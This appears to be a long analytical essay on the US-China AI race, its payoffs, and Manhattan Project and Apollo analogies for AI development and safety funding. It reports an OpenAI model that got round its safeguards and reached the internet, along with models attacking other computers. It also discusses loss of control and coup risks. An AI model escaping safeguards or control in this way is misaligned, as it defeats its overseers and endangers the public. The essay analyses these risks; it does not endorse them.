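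Scharre, too, fears that armies which *believe* they are in a race will skimp on testing and field systems that fail in a crisis. The US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, has since ordered the armed forces to adopt AI widely, arguing that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. This claim about payoffs could be false even if every other army is hurrying too.

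### Whether there is a finish line

The White House's AI Action Plan compares competition in AI to the space race, which ended when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply that AI has no such endpoint, that rivals will keep gaining capabilities, and that a temporary lead brings modest rewards.

They also argue that the leader's advances help its rivals catch up. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says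 that three Chinese companies did this to its models, using more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where a few producers have stayed ahead for decades. They attribute this to factories and practical know-how that rivals can't copy from a paper. The distinction is fair, but AI depends on those chips, so a country that controls them may hold a more durable lead than one that only has the best model.

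People who believe in the race have a good counterargument, which is that an AI system that improves itself could create a finish line where none existed. Suppose a rival is four months behind. If capability, on some measure, doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.26 times as capable as the rival's. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, the same four-month lead makes them 16 times as capable. A small lead could then briefly become a decisive strategic advantage.

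Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns as progress runs into shortages of chips and electricity, and they expect the rival to catch up once its own systems begin to improve themselves. They may be right about the eventual outcome, but a rival that makes the same rapid progress four months later is still far behind in the meantime, and the leader might use that time. On their account, a lasting victory would require the leader to conquer the other country, destroy its capacity for AI research and monitor it indefinitely, or threaten it with annihilation. They think a government with such plans should tell its voters. They also doubt that AI could disable China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to networks.

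Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add other obstacles. Dominance may require being many steps ahead rather than one, because an army needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take longer to produce than software. The rival may steal the leading model. Most observers put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five means resisting the most determined states. A government that expects to be dominated may also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

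Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply to the self-improvement argument that a country has an advantage only while someone there controls the systems. They argue that an intelligence explosion would make it more likely that nobody controls them, since development would be at its fastest and least careful. This reply depends on alignment being hard. Someone who expects AI systems to do what they are told even while rapidly redesigning themselves has no reason to accept it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also say that none of their doubts about a decisive advantage is conclusive.

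The same two philosophers extended the argument with Matthew Rendall in October 2026, so the later paper is not an independent second opinion. Its "triple risk" consists of losing the race, setting off a war, and losing control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. Rendall and colleagues think the third is new and that any analysis that omits it is drastically incomplete.

Rendall and colleagues use the three risks to argue against Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a large American lead. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead makes caution possible, because the country in front can use some of it to work on alignment and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Amodei's plan to slow down by as much as democracies are ahead relies on similar reasoning. Rendall and colleagues object that, for this to work, China would have to stand by while the United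 States reached superintelligence, and then either accept American terms or be defeated with bearable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help an American dictator as well as a Chinese one.

Rendall and colleagues are more cautious about the danger of war than their summary suggests. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if the rival's systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The finish line is credible only in that case, so the prize for winning would come with a greater danger of war.

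To win in Aschenbrenner's sense, a country must therefore do much more than get there first. Its intelligence explosion must be too fast for rivals to catch up through theft or sabotage, but orderly enough that people working in a hurry can control it. This combination is possible, and a government that thinks it likely has a reason to race.

### Whether rivals are immovable

Someone who accepts all of this may still object that the other side will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it is certain of that, because they think nobody is entitled to be certain. By racing, a country helps persuade its rival that it must race too. Events in 2026 provide some evidence about how firmly rivals are committed to racing, though more about companies than countries.

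In February this year, Anthropic, a leading AI company, changed its policy to reflect a belief that its rivals would not stop. It withdrew its commitment to pause if its models became too powerful to control. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic reasoned in the new policy that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

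OpenAI then slowed down on its own after the Hugging Face incident in July. In August it also could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the critical level of hacking ability defined in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company admitted "great cost and delays" and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

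In September Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with other laboratories. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) warned that the laboratories might find it hard to agree. Later that month OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet. Its main rival, Anthropic, did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said, days before the delay, that it had no need to pause if it kept to the safeguards it had described.

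According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Anthropic decided at the end of November to put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable. The same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

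One would expect this from companies in the middle row of the payoff table, where each is willing to stop if the other seems to be stopping. But it isn't proof, because Amodei described the delay as a precaution and both companies had their own reasons to slow down. A developer whose models attack other people's computers has reason to slow down even without competitors. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety group Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost still more researchers if it had not paused. The pauses are therefore better evidence that speed can be against a company's own interest, as Grace suspected, than that rivals will make sacrifices for each other.

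The pauses were also short, and outsiders could not check them. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report in the Chinese business press, relayed the suspicion that "paused for safety" might become a laboratory's excuse for a disappointing training run. It also said that OpenAI's investors were unhappy that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. If a rival can't tell a real pause from a marketing exercise, it has little reason to pause too. This is a practical argument for outside inspection, which would make each pause more valuable to the company that takes it.

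Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not obviously racing to superintelligence, and that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that researchers still moved between countries and that companies gave away many leading models, neither of which one would expect in a real race to AGI. This evidence is reason to doubt that a race between states had begun, but it doesn't show what China would do if it came to believe that superintelligence offered a decisive advantage.

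In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, so Lewis's claim in his CEPA article that neither government was willing to enter security negotiations is out of date. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

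The United States and China are talking, so their positions may not be fixed, and an incident channel might stop an accident from turning into a war. But neither country has accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI, let alone one that the other can check, so nobody has yet tested whether China would slow down if the United States did. Suspicion is strong on the Chinese side as well. A commentary from Fudan University argues that an arrangement for pacing AI would last only if both countries took part, and that Anthropic is helping to promote one as a way to strengthen its market position.

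Powers can also influence their rivals with threats. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, each power would warn the others that it will sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, by cyberattack if possible and by missile as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about it. It might gain time, but only until developers need less computing power and can do without large, visible data centres. If data centres became hard to hack, missiles would be the only means of sabotage left, and a mistaken belief about what was happening inside a data centre could start a nuclear war.

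Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing alignment research as a less demanding first step, which makes sense even if the contest is a true arms race. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it gained nothing from a Soviet accident. No country gains from its rival losing control of a superintelligence either, so each has a selfish reason to share what it learns. The parallel is weaker when a method for controlling AI also makes it more useful, because a model that reliably follows instructions is a better product and a better weapon, whereas a lock does not improve a warhead.

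## The Manhattan Project as a model for building advanced AI

The Manhattan Project is American officials' favourite model for how a government should run a race to advanced AI. The United States Army ran this secret programme from 1942. It built the first atomic bombs and exploded one in New Mexico in July 1945, in a test called Trinity. It is the best-known example of a crash programme, a large, centrally funded effort to reach one defined technical goal quickly. Calling for a Manhattan Project for AI implies that a dangerous rival is also trying to build advanced AI, that enough money and talent will produce it, and that the state should direct the work.

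### What officials have proposed and funded

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security, made the most explicit proposal in its *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 members voted for the report. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. The commission named no sum, but it asked Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked Congress to have the defense secretary give the industry's supplies a "DX rating", which puts an order ahead of other customers' orders.

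This is quite different from a secret government laboratory. One of the commissioners, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with companies, as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had. Companies did do much of the wartime work. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium plant. But it did so for a fee of one dollar, and the government owned everything the plant produced, whereas AI companies own their models and sell them to the public.

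Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the comparison more loosely. In Albuquerque in February 2025, he praised the wartime project for ending the war early and saving American lives, and said that AI was a second one (Grover 2025). Three days later, he called AI "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which grew out of the wartime project. According to WPLN, he considered it just as critical that the United States win "this race". The laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* describes the occasion, a day when scientists from nine national laboratories tried out leading AI models. Wright promised to promote nuclear power for AI but announced no crash programme or budget, and he was using the comparison to describe the progress that AI companies were already making.

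In November 2025 President Trump applied the comparison to an actual programme. His executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order begins with the race for dominance in AI, but it sets up a platform for science. The Department of Energy is to connect the government's supercomputers and scientific data, train models on the data, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The order does not direct anyone to build AGI, and the spending depends on Congress.

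The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 12 awards worth $159 million, which brought the first year's total to 297 projects. The recipients will simulate a fusion device, expand a database of RNA structures and design microchips that can survive in space. The department calls the AI in these projects "Super Intelligence", though the projects use AI as a scientific tool and do not attempt to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

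Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that, after a year, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. Companies had committed $2.5 billion, in forms such as computing power and access to models. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work in the 2027 fiscal year. The mission's director, Darío Gil, told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was limiting its impact. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil also disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

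The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in 2019 dollars, so ten years of funding at the Senate's figure would total less than a sixth of that. Gil calls Genesis "a decade-long endeavor" that aims to double scientific productivity, whereas the wartime project produced two kinds of bomb in three years. The White House used the comparison to convey urgency, although the programme is neither secret nor especially fast, and Congress debates its budget like any other.

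### The case for state direction, secrecy and speed

The commissioners did mean a race to AGI, and their argument is mainly about speed. Kuiken thinks it is critical that the United States move first. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Randall Schriver, also a commissioner, told Axios he worried less about a lack of regulation than about being "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

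State direction would speed up an AI project if developers are short of chips and electricity, because a government can give it priority. Kuiken also had a political reason. When Axios asked him about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. He accepted that there would be risks to confront along the way, but his answer didn't address whether any owner could control the system.

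Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for secrecy in a 2024 essay. A trained model is a file, so a spy who copies it gets the benefit of the money and research that produced it. Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies guard their secrets far too poorly to keep out a determined state, and he expected the government to take charge of building superintelligence before the end of the decade. If caution depends on having a lead, as he believed, then a leader whose model is stolen loses its safety margin as well as its advantage.

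The wartime record only partly supports this argument. Hatz, in her review of research on nuclear analogies, reports Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. Ord concluded that an AI project's key ideas would leak even if it were as secure as Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, and that its rivals would stay close behind. He therefore rejects plans to leave AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because the leading project would have little time to do it. Other scholars in the review argue that secrecy also leads to worse decisions within a project, because people cannot discuss their work, and that it destroys the trust needed for later agreements.

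### A race against a programme that Germany had dropped

Kuiken also told his fellow commissioners to assume that China would surprise them rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. The scientists who pressed for the atomic bomb thought about Germany in much the same way.

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. After German chemists split the uranium atom in 1938, he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilárd had helped to write. In it, Einstein asked only for a link between the government and the physicists, faster experiments and a supply of uranium. Roosevelt approved a serious programme on 9 October 1941, and the Army took it over the following year.

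By then Germany was giving up on building a bomb. Early in 1942 its army concluded that one would come too late to affect the war. In June, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg had briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, the government settled for modest research. The physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, and the rest of the war industry needed the materials and workers. Speer later recalled that Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stop once it had started. Army officials and Speer were mostly responsible for the decision, though some accounts attribute it to Hitler.

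*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, calls the German project "a dud" that was nowhere near a working weapon when the war ended. *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, an opinion column in Common Dreams, agrees that Germany had abandoned its attempt at a weapon by the time the American project gathered momentum. A few German physicists kept trying to build a reactor until 1945, but the Americans had no rival in the race for a bomb during nearly the whole of the Manhattan Project.

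The scientists' fear of a German bomb was reasonable given what they knew. Even a one in ten chance of one would have given Szilárd good grounds for wanting an American bomb. Continuing the work is harder to excuse from late 1944, when an Allied intelligence mission following the armies through France found German physicists' papers showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around that time, the only scientist to resign on ethical grounds. The others carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July, Szilárd and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender, and to make the decision himself. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

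Supporters of the project, such as Wright, can say that it found another purpose in ending the war with Japan. That may be a good defence of what the government did, but it isn't why the scientists joined. A crash programme gathers staff, factories and political backers, and these remain even when the original threat turns out to be imaginary.

Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when secret estimates convinced Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. He and his colleagues worked 70-hour weeks on the problem, and he didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. In 1961 he learned that the Soviets had four such missiles, while the United States had about 40.

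Two races driven by mistaken fears do not show that every such fear is mistaken. American officials expected the Soviets to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took them four years. So Kuiken is right that a rival can be further ahead than anyone thinks. But a government that decides to act as though it is behind will spend just as much and take the same risks even if its rival is not racing. Before starting a crash programme to build AGI, the United States would have good reason to find out whether China is racing, which Rendall and colleagues doubt.

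### The fear that a bomb would ignite the air

The bomb's designers also had to consider whether it could cause human extinction. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might heat the surrounding air, spread and burn the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, took the problem to Arthur Compton, the head of the project's work in Chicago. Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

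Hans Bethe, another of the physicists, soon worked out that ignition was extremely unlikely. At the temperatures a bomb could produce, air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. The Trinity test went ahead, and Teller and two colleagues later set out the full calculation in a Los Alamos report. They found a margin of safety even under pessimistic assumptions, though they still thought further work desirable.

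The physicists set a good example for AI developers by taking a strange-sounding danger seriously and checking it before the test. They could check it because they knew the relevant physics well, whereas nobody has an equivalent theory of how a superintelligent system would behave. The example is also disturbing because a handful of people decided in secret how much certainty was enough for everyone else.

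Compton's rule is stricter than the one most governments would probably follow. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine that the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that regards domination as no better than extinction will go ahead, because 10 per cent is less than 20.

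The answer changes if extinction is much worse than domination. Suppose a Chinese system would also have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. If the United States holds back, it faces a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of domination. Building first raises the chance of extinction by 8 percentage points to remove the chance of domination, and is worth it only if extinction is less than two and a quarter times as bad as domination. Compton plainly thought extinction was far worse than that.

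### Where the comparison fails

Martin and Halina argue that the Manhattan Project succeeded so quickly because it required little new physics. Physicists had worked out the principles of fission before the project began. Most of its money went on engineering problems, such as separating the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction from the common form. The problem was also narrow, and after the Trinity test everyone knew it was solved. AI researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI, let alone how to test for it.

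Part of this argument is out of date. In about 2019, Martin and Halina thought a crash programme for AI would be a risky investment because nobody understood the principles of intelligence. Companies have since made rapid progress without that understanding, largely by training bigger models with more data and computing power. They also spend far more than the governments whose AI strategies Martin and Halina thought too small to compare with the Manhattan Project. So money can buy progress in AI, but there is still no equivalent of the Trinity test, after which a government could declare the emergency over and end the project. A commission that wants a project to "acquire" AGI would have to define what would count as acquiring it.

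The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times column, argues that the Manhattan Project and AI development differ mainly in their political economy. The Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy and began an era of government-funded university science, which the Trump administration opposes. Private companies developed AI out of the technology behind search engines and advertising. They first paid for it from their own large cash reserves, but the race to AGI has made them depend on Wall Street.

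Tooze thinks officials like the comparison because it is both dramatic and reassuring. It suggests that scientists with a strong moral sense are in charge, under a government at war with fascism, when the leading figures are businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest. Oppenheimer had no company that could profit from his warnings, but when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and asked for limits on the pace of development, people immediately suspected them of trying to protect their market position.

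The contrast is slightly overstated, because commercial interest in a threat is not new. Tooze cites an estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996. Much of that went to private contractors, who worked to keep Washington alarmed. But the arms contractors had one customer, which could cancel an order, while an AI company with millions of customers and large debts would keep going without the government's money.

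He also points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy a city but not a civilisation. Nuclear weapons did not endanger humanity as a whole until the hydrogen bombs of the 1950s. The Manhattan Project's scientists briefly feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but after Bethe's calculations they did not believe that success itself might kill everyone. Some leaders of AI companies do believe that their own work might kill everyone if it succeeds. Comparing it to the Manhattan Project therefore makes the stakes of building superintelligence look smaller than its builders think they are.

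The clearest difference is that an AI company can release a model to millions of people, whereas the Army did not offer plutonium to the public. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful general-purpose technology in the nuclear world. Much of the harm that Gibbons fears would come after a model's release, when some people use it to attack infrastructure or design a biological weapon.

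Supporters of a state project could answer that it would remove this difference, because a government could keep its most capable system secret. That would reduce misuse by the public, but it would not affect models that companies had already released. Outside researchers, who find many of the faults in public models, also could not examine the secret one. The commission's version, built on contracts with companies that also sell to the public, would not settle which models stay secret.

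Nuclear history is still worth considering despite these differences. Hatz reports that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed handing atomic technology to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, partly because it looked like a way to make America's lead permanent. China may see an American offer the same way if the United States makes it after winning a race to AGI.

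### Why the race might defeat itself

Supporters of an American superintelligence project believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these beliefs for the sake of argument, but conclude that anyone who holds them should be afraid to race.

Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they warn that a rival which expects to be dominated, here because a superintelligence could disable its nuclear weapons, may attack the project's data centres or steal its model. They add that preventing one makes the other more likely. If China or Russia can steal the model, the United States loses its lead, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out:

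- China has not noticed how important superintelligence is. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no race to win.
- The United States keeps its progress secret. But the project would need huge amounts of electricity, many chips and well-known researchers, all of which a rival can watch.
- China thinks it may win, and so doesn't attack. But then the race is so close that nobody can spare time for safety.

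Even if no war breaks out, the project has to keep control of the system it builds. A decisive advantage requires the sort of sudden jump in ability that makes control hardest, and losing control would be most dangerous with a system that can defeat the world's armies.

The last danger is that a system that gives the United States power over other countries also gives the few people who control it power over other Americans, which makes a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner hoped to rely on the Constitution's division of power to prevent this. Katzke and Futerman reply that a project built quickly and in secret would give the courts, Congress and voters little chance to restrain it.

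They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives these results only if one reads the second country's payoff first.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. The threshold is low because they value mutual restraint five times as much as winning, which people who want to race deny.

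The argument works best against someone who expects superintelligence to be decisive and also expects China to stand by while America builds it. It works less well against a government that tries to finish first because it believes China won't notice the importance of superintelligence for another two years. Katzke and Futerman's answer, that a country whose rival isn't racing has no reason to race, doesn't cover a rival that starts late. They would have to argue instead that such a project would be hard to keep secret for two years.

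Someone can also want an American lead without believing in a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right, rivals have less reason to attack. But a government that agrees with him also has less reason to hurry, because coming second would not be fatal. Katzke and Futerman similarly say the United States can keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, and in 2024 they thought this was still the dominant view in American politics.

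Their hope for a treaty rests on a weaker claim, that a superintelligence project would look so different from civilian AI, and have so few links to the rest of the economy, that inspectors could tell the two apart. That would be true of a secret laboratory in the desert. But if Tooze is right about where AI comes from, superintelligence is most likely to be built by companies whose products are already part of the economy. Inspectors might then have to look for unusually large training runs instead of unusual buildings. Some of the research Hatz reviews suggests this could work, because advanced chips come from few suppliers and are easier to count than software.

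### Responsibility in a few hands

Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful on one point, the danger of giving enormous responsibility to single individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch from anywhere on Earth without anyone else's consent. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. The harm would be slower and less direct than a nuclear strike, but in both cases much depends on one person's judgment. The president, unlike these executives, is elected, but most Americans are still uneasy about the president's sole authority, and some members of Congress have proposed laws to limit it.

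Martin and Halina think the comparison between the Manhattan Project and AI does hold as a warning to the scientists involved. The project succeeded as engineering, but the people who understood the bomb best had little say in what became of it. The Franck Report, written by a group of Chicago physicists, predicted a nuclear arms race and urged the government not to use the weapon. Szilárd's petition didn't reach Truman before the bombing because it went up through the Army, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to it. AI researchers can now resign, speak to journalists or move to another company, and several have done so. In a secret state project they would lose much of that freedom, and the decision about what to do with a superintelligence would pass from a chief executive to the president, who already has sole authority over nuclear weapons.

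## The Apollo programme and crash programmes for AI safety

Some people invoke the Manhattan Project because they want to make AI safe. Daniel Poneman (2024), a former US deputy energy secretary, wrote in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that many people were asking whether the US government needed such a project, either to advance AI or to put guardrails around it. Those who want guardrails also invoke the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969 and has more positive associations than the atomic bomb. Both comparisons imply that alignment is a hard technical problem that enough money, talent and urgency will solve.

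### What the proposals ask for

The economist Samuel Hammond made a detailed proposal in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Forecasters had moved their date for a weak form of AGI from about 2040 to 2026 within two years, and he thought ordinary government procedure was too slow.

Hammond's project would have power over companies as well as money for research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety. They could continue low-risk work as before, but would have to accept safety tests and outside audits for models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4. The riskiest training runs could take place only in government data centres disconnected from outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet. Academics would also get access to large models to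 study how they work internally.

Hammond thought several billion dollars would pay for models far beyond what companies could profitably build. GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train, and he put the whole Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money. He wanted to learn what such models could do years before they reached the market. If one turned out hostile, he would rather catch it under controlled conditions.

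The same month, Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) called for a "San Francisco Project", in which the brightest minds would work out how to build safe AI before anyone created AGI. *A+AI* (2024) suggested a staff of many thousands of researchers, perhaps tens of thousands. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about 40,500 people, not counting construction workers. The project *A+AI* proposed would be under international control, perhaps through the new network of AI safety institutes, and its goals would include alignment and better deepfake detection.

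In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) uses Apollo as a standard of seriousness. Its engineers worked out minute details, ran simulation after simulation and planned for remote possibilities. He sees nothing like this in AI, where companies drop safety commitments that become hard to keep and plan to have AI systems solve alignment for them. He recalls a scene from the film *Apollo 13* in which engineers have to cut a damaged spacecraft's power use to 12 amps. One protests that nobody can run a vacuum cleaner on 12 amps, but the astronauts will die unless the engineers meet the limit. Dickens's comparison is fair even if a crash programme for alignment would fail, because it concerns how carefully people work, not how a government should organise them.

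### The money

The usual measure of a crash programme's scale comes from Deborah Stine's 2009 report for the US Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, which compares the two projects with energy research. According to Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests*, each project took about 0.4 per cent of US GDP in its peak years, while energy research never took more than 0.1 per cent. Over their full duration, the Manhattan Project averaged $4.4 billion a year and Apollo $7 billion, in 2008 dollars.

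The forum post *Are you really in a race?* puts 0.4 per cent of GDP at about $84 billion a year. The American economy has since passed $30 trillion, so the same share would now be more than $120 billion. Hammond's figure for the entire Manhattan Project, $24 billion, is a fifth of that because it adjusts only for inflation, while the share of GDP also reflects an economy that has grown many times over since 1945. A politician who promises a Manhattan Project for AI safety could therefore mean a few billion dollars a year or more than a hundred billion.

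Spending on AI safety is far below the higher figure, though it is rising fast. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists early estimates, including $40 million from effective altruists in 2019 and Ord's range of $10 million to $50 million for all work on AI risk in 2020. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview, which advises donors, directed over $60 million in 2025. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, a pace of about $350 million a year. Governments give less. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has raised £27 million for its Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 and has awarded 60 grants. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* sets the maximum grant at £1 million and says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. Even $1 billion a year from all outside funders would be less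 than a hundredth of what Apollo's peak share of GDP would come to now.

These sums exclude AI companies' own spending on safety, which may well be larger. Dickens says that work on AI's capabilities gets over 100 times as much investment as safety, but he gives no source. In *Alignment, Containment, and Fear*, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis (2026) wants every leading company to publish each quarter the share of its computing power that goes to alignment. He recalls that OpenAI pledged 20 per cent in 2023. That was probably the closest any company has come to a crash programme for alignment. OpenAI gave a team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence, but disbanded it within a year.

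The gap is also smaller if the comparison is with only the scientific part of the bomb project. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* reports that the plants that produced uranium and plutonium took about 80 per cent of the money, and Los Alamos only 4 per cent. On Hammond's figure, 4 per cent is just under $1 billion, spread over several years. AI safety researchers may already receive about as much as the bomb's designers did. The researchers could use more, especially for computing power, but the designers also had the advantage of knowing what they were supposed to make.

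### Whether alignment is a problem one can solve

A crash programme needs a defined goal and a test that tells its managers when they have reached it. The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung question whether alignment has either, in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026). (Dung also co-wrote the case against racing to AGI.) They find that people who talk about "solving the alignment problem" often make some of these five assumptions:

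1. Alignment is binary, so a system either has it or doesn't.
2. It is a natural kind, a category like gold or uranium whose boundaries don't depend on how people choose to draw them.
3. It is mainly a technical and scientific problem.
4. People can realistically achieve it.
5. They can define it clearly in terms of something they can measure.

The first atomic bomb fits all five assumptions well enough. It would either explode or not, a chain reaction is the same thing whatever people call it, and the Trinity test showed immediately that the bomb worked. Friederich and Dung argue that each assumption may be false of alignment.

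It is doubtful that a crash programme could finish the work of AI safety, because an AI system may behave well in nearly every situation and badly in a few. That might be acceptable in a chatbot but not in a system that runs a power grid. The forum post *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares the search for a solution to expecting a paper on how to achieve permanent marital bliss, since people have to keep working at a marriage. A commenter replied that an automated system that was good at this upkeep would count as a solution. Perhaps it would, but someone would have to keep checking that the system still worked, so the project could never end.

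*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) observes that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning. Advocates of a large research effort define it differently. In *A+AI*, an aligned system has goals compatible with humanity's wellbeing. For Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, alignment means ensuring that AI systems do what humans want. These definitions conflict whenever someone wants something harmful. *A+AI* quotes critics who think a crash project would fail because "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" about what AI safety means. *A+AI* treats this as a reason to start small rather than a fatal objection.

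The third assumption is also doubtful, because the disagreement is partly about values. No experiment can establish whether a model should help a government watch its citizens. Dung argues in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that value choices strongly influence alignment research, that researchers handle this influence badly, and that the public should help examine it.

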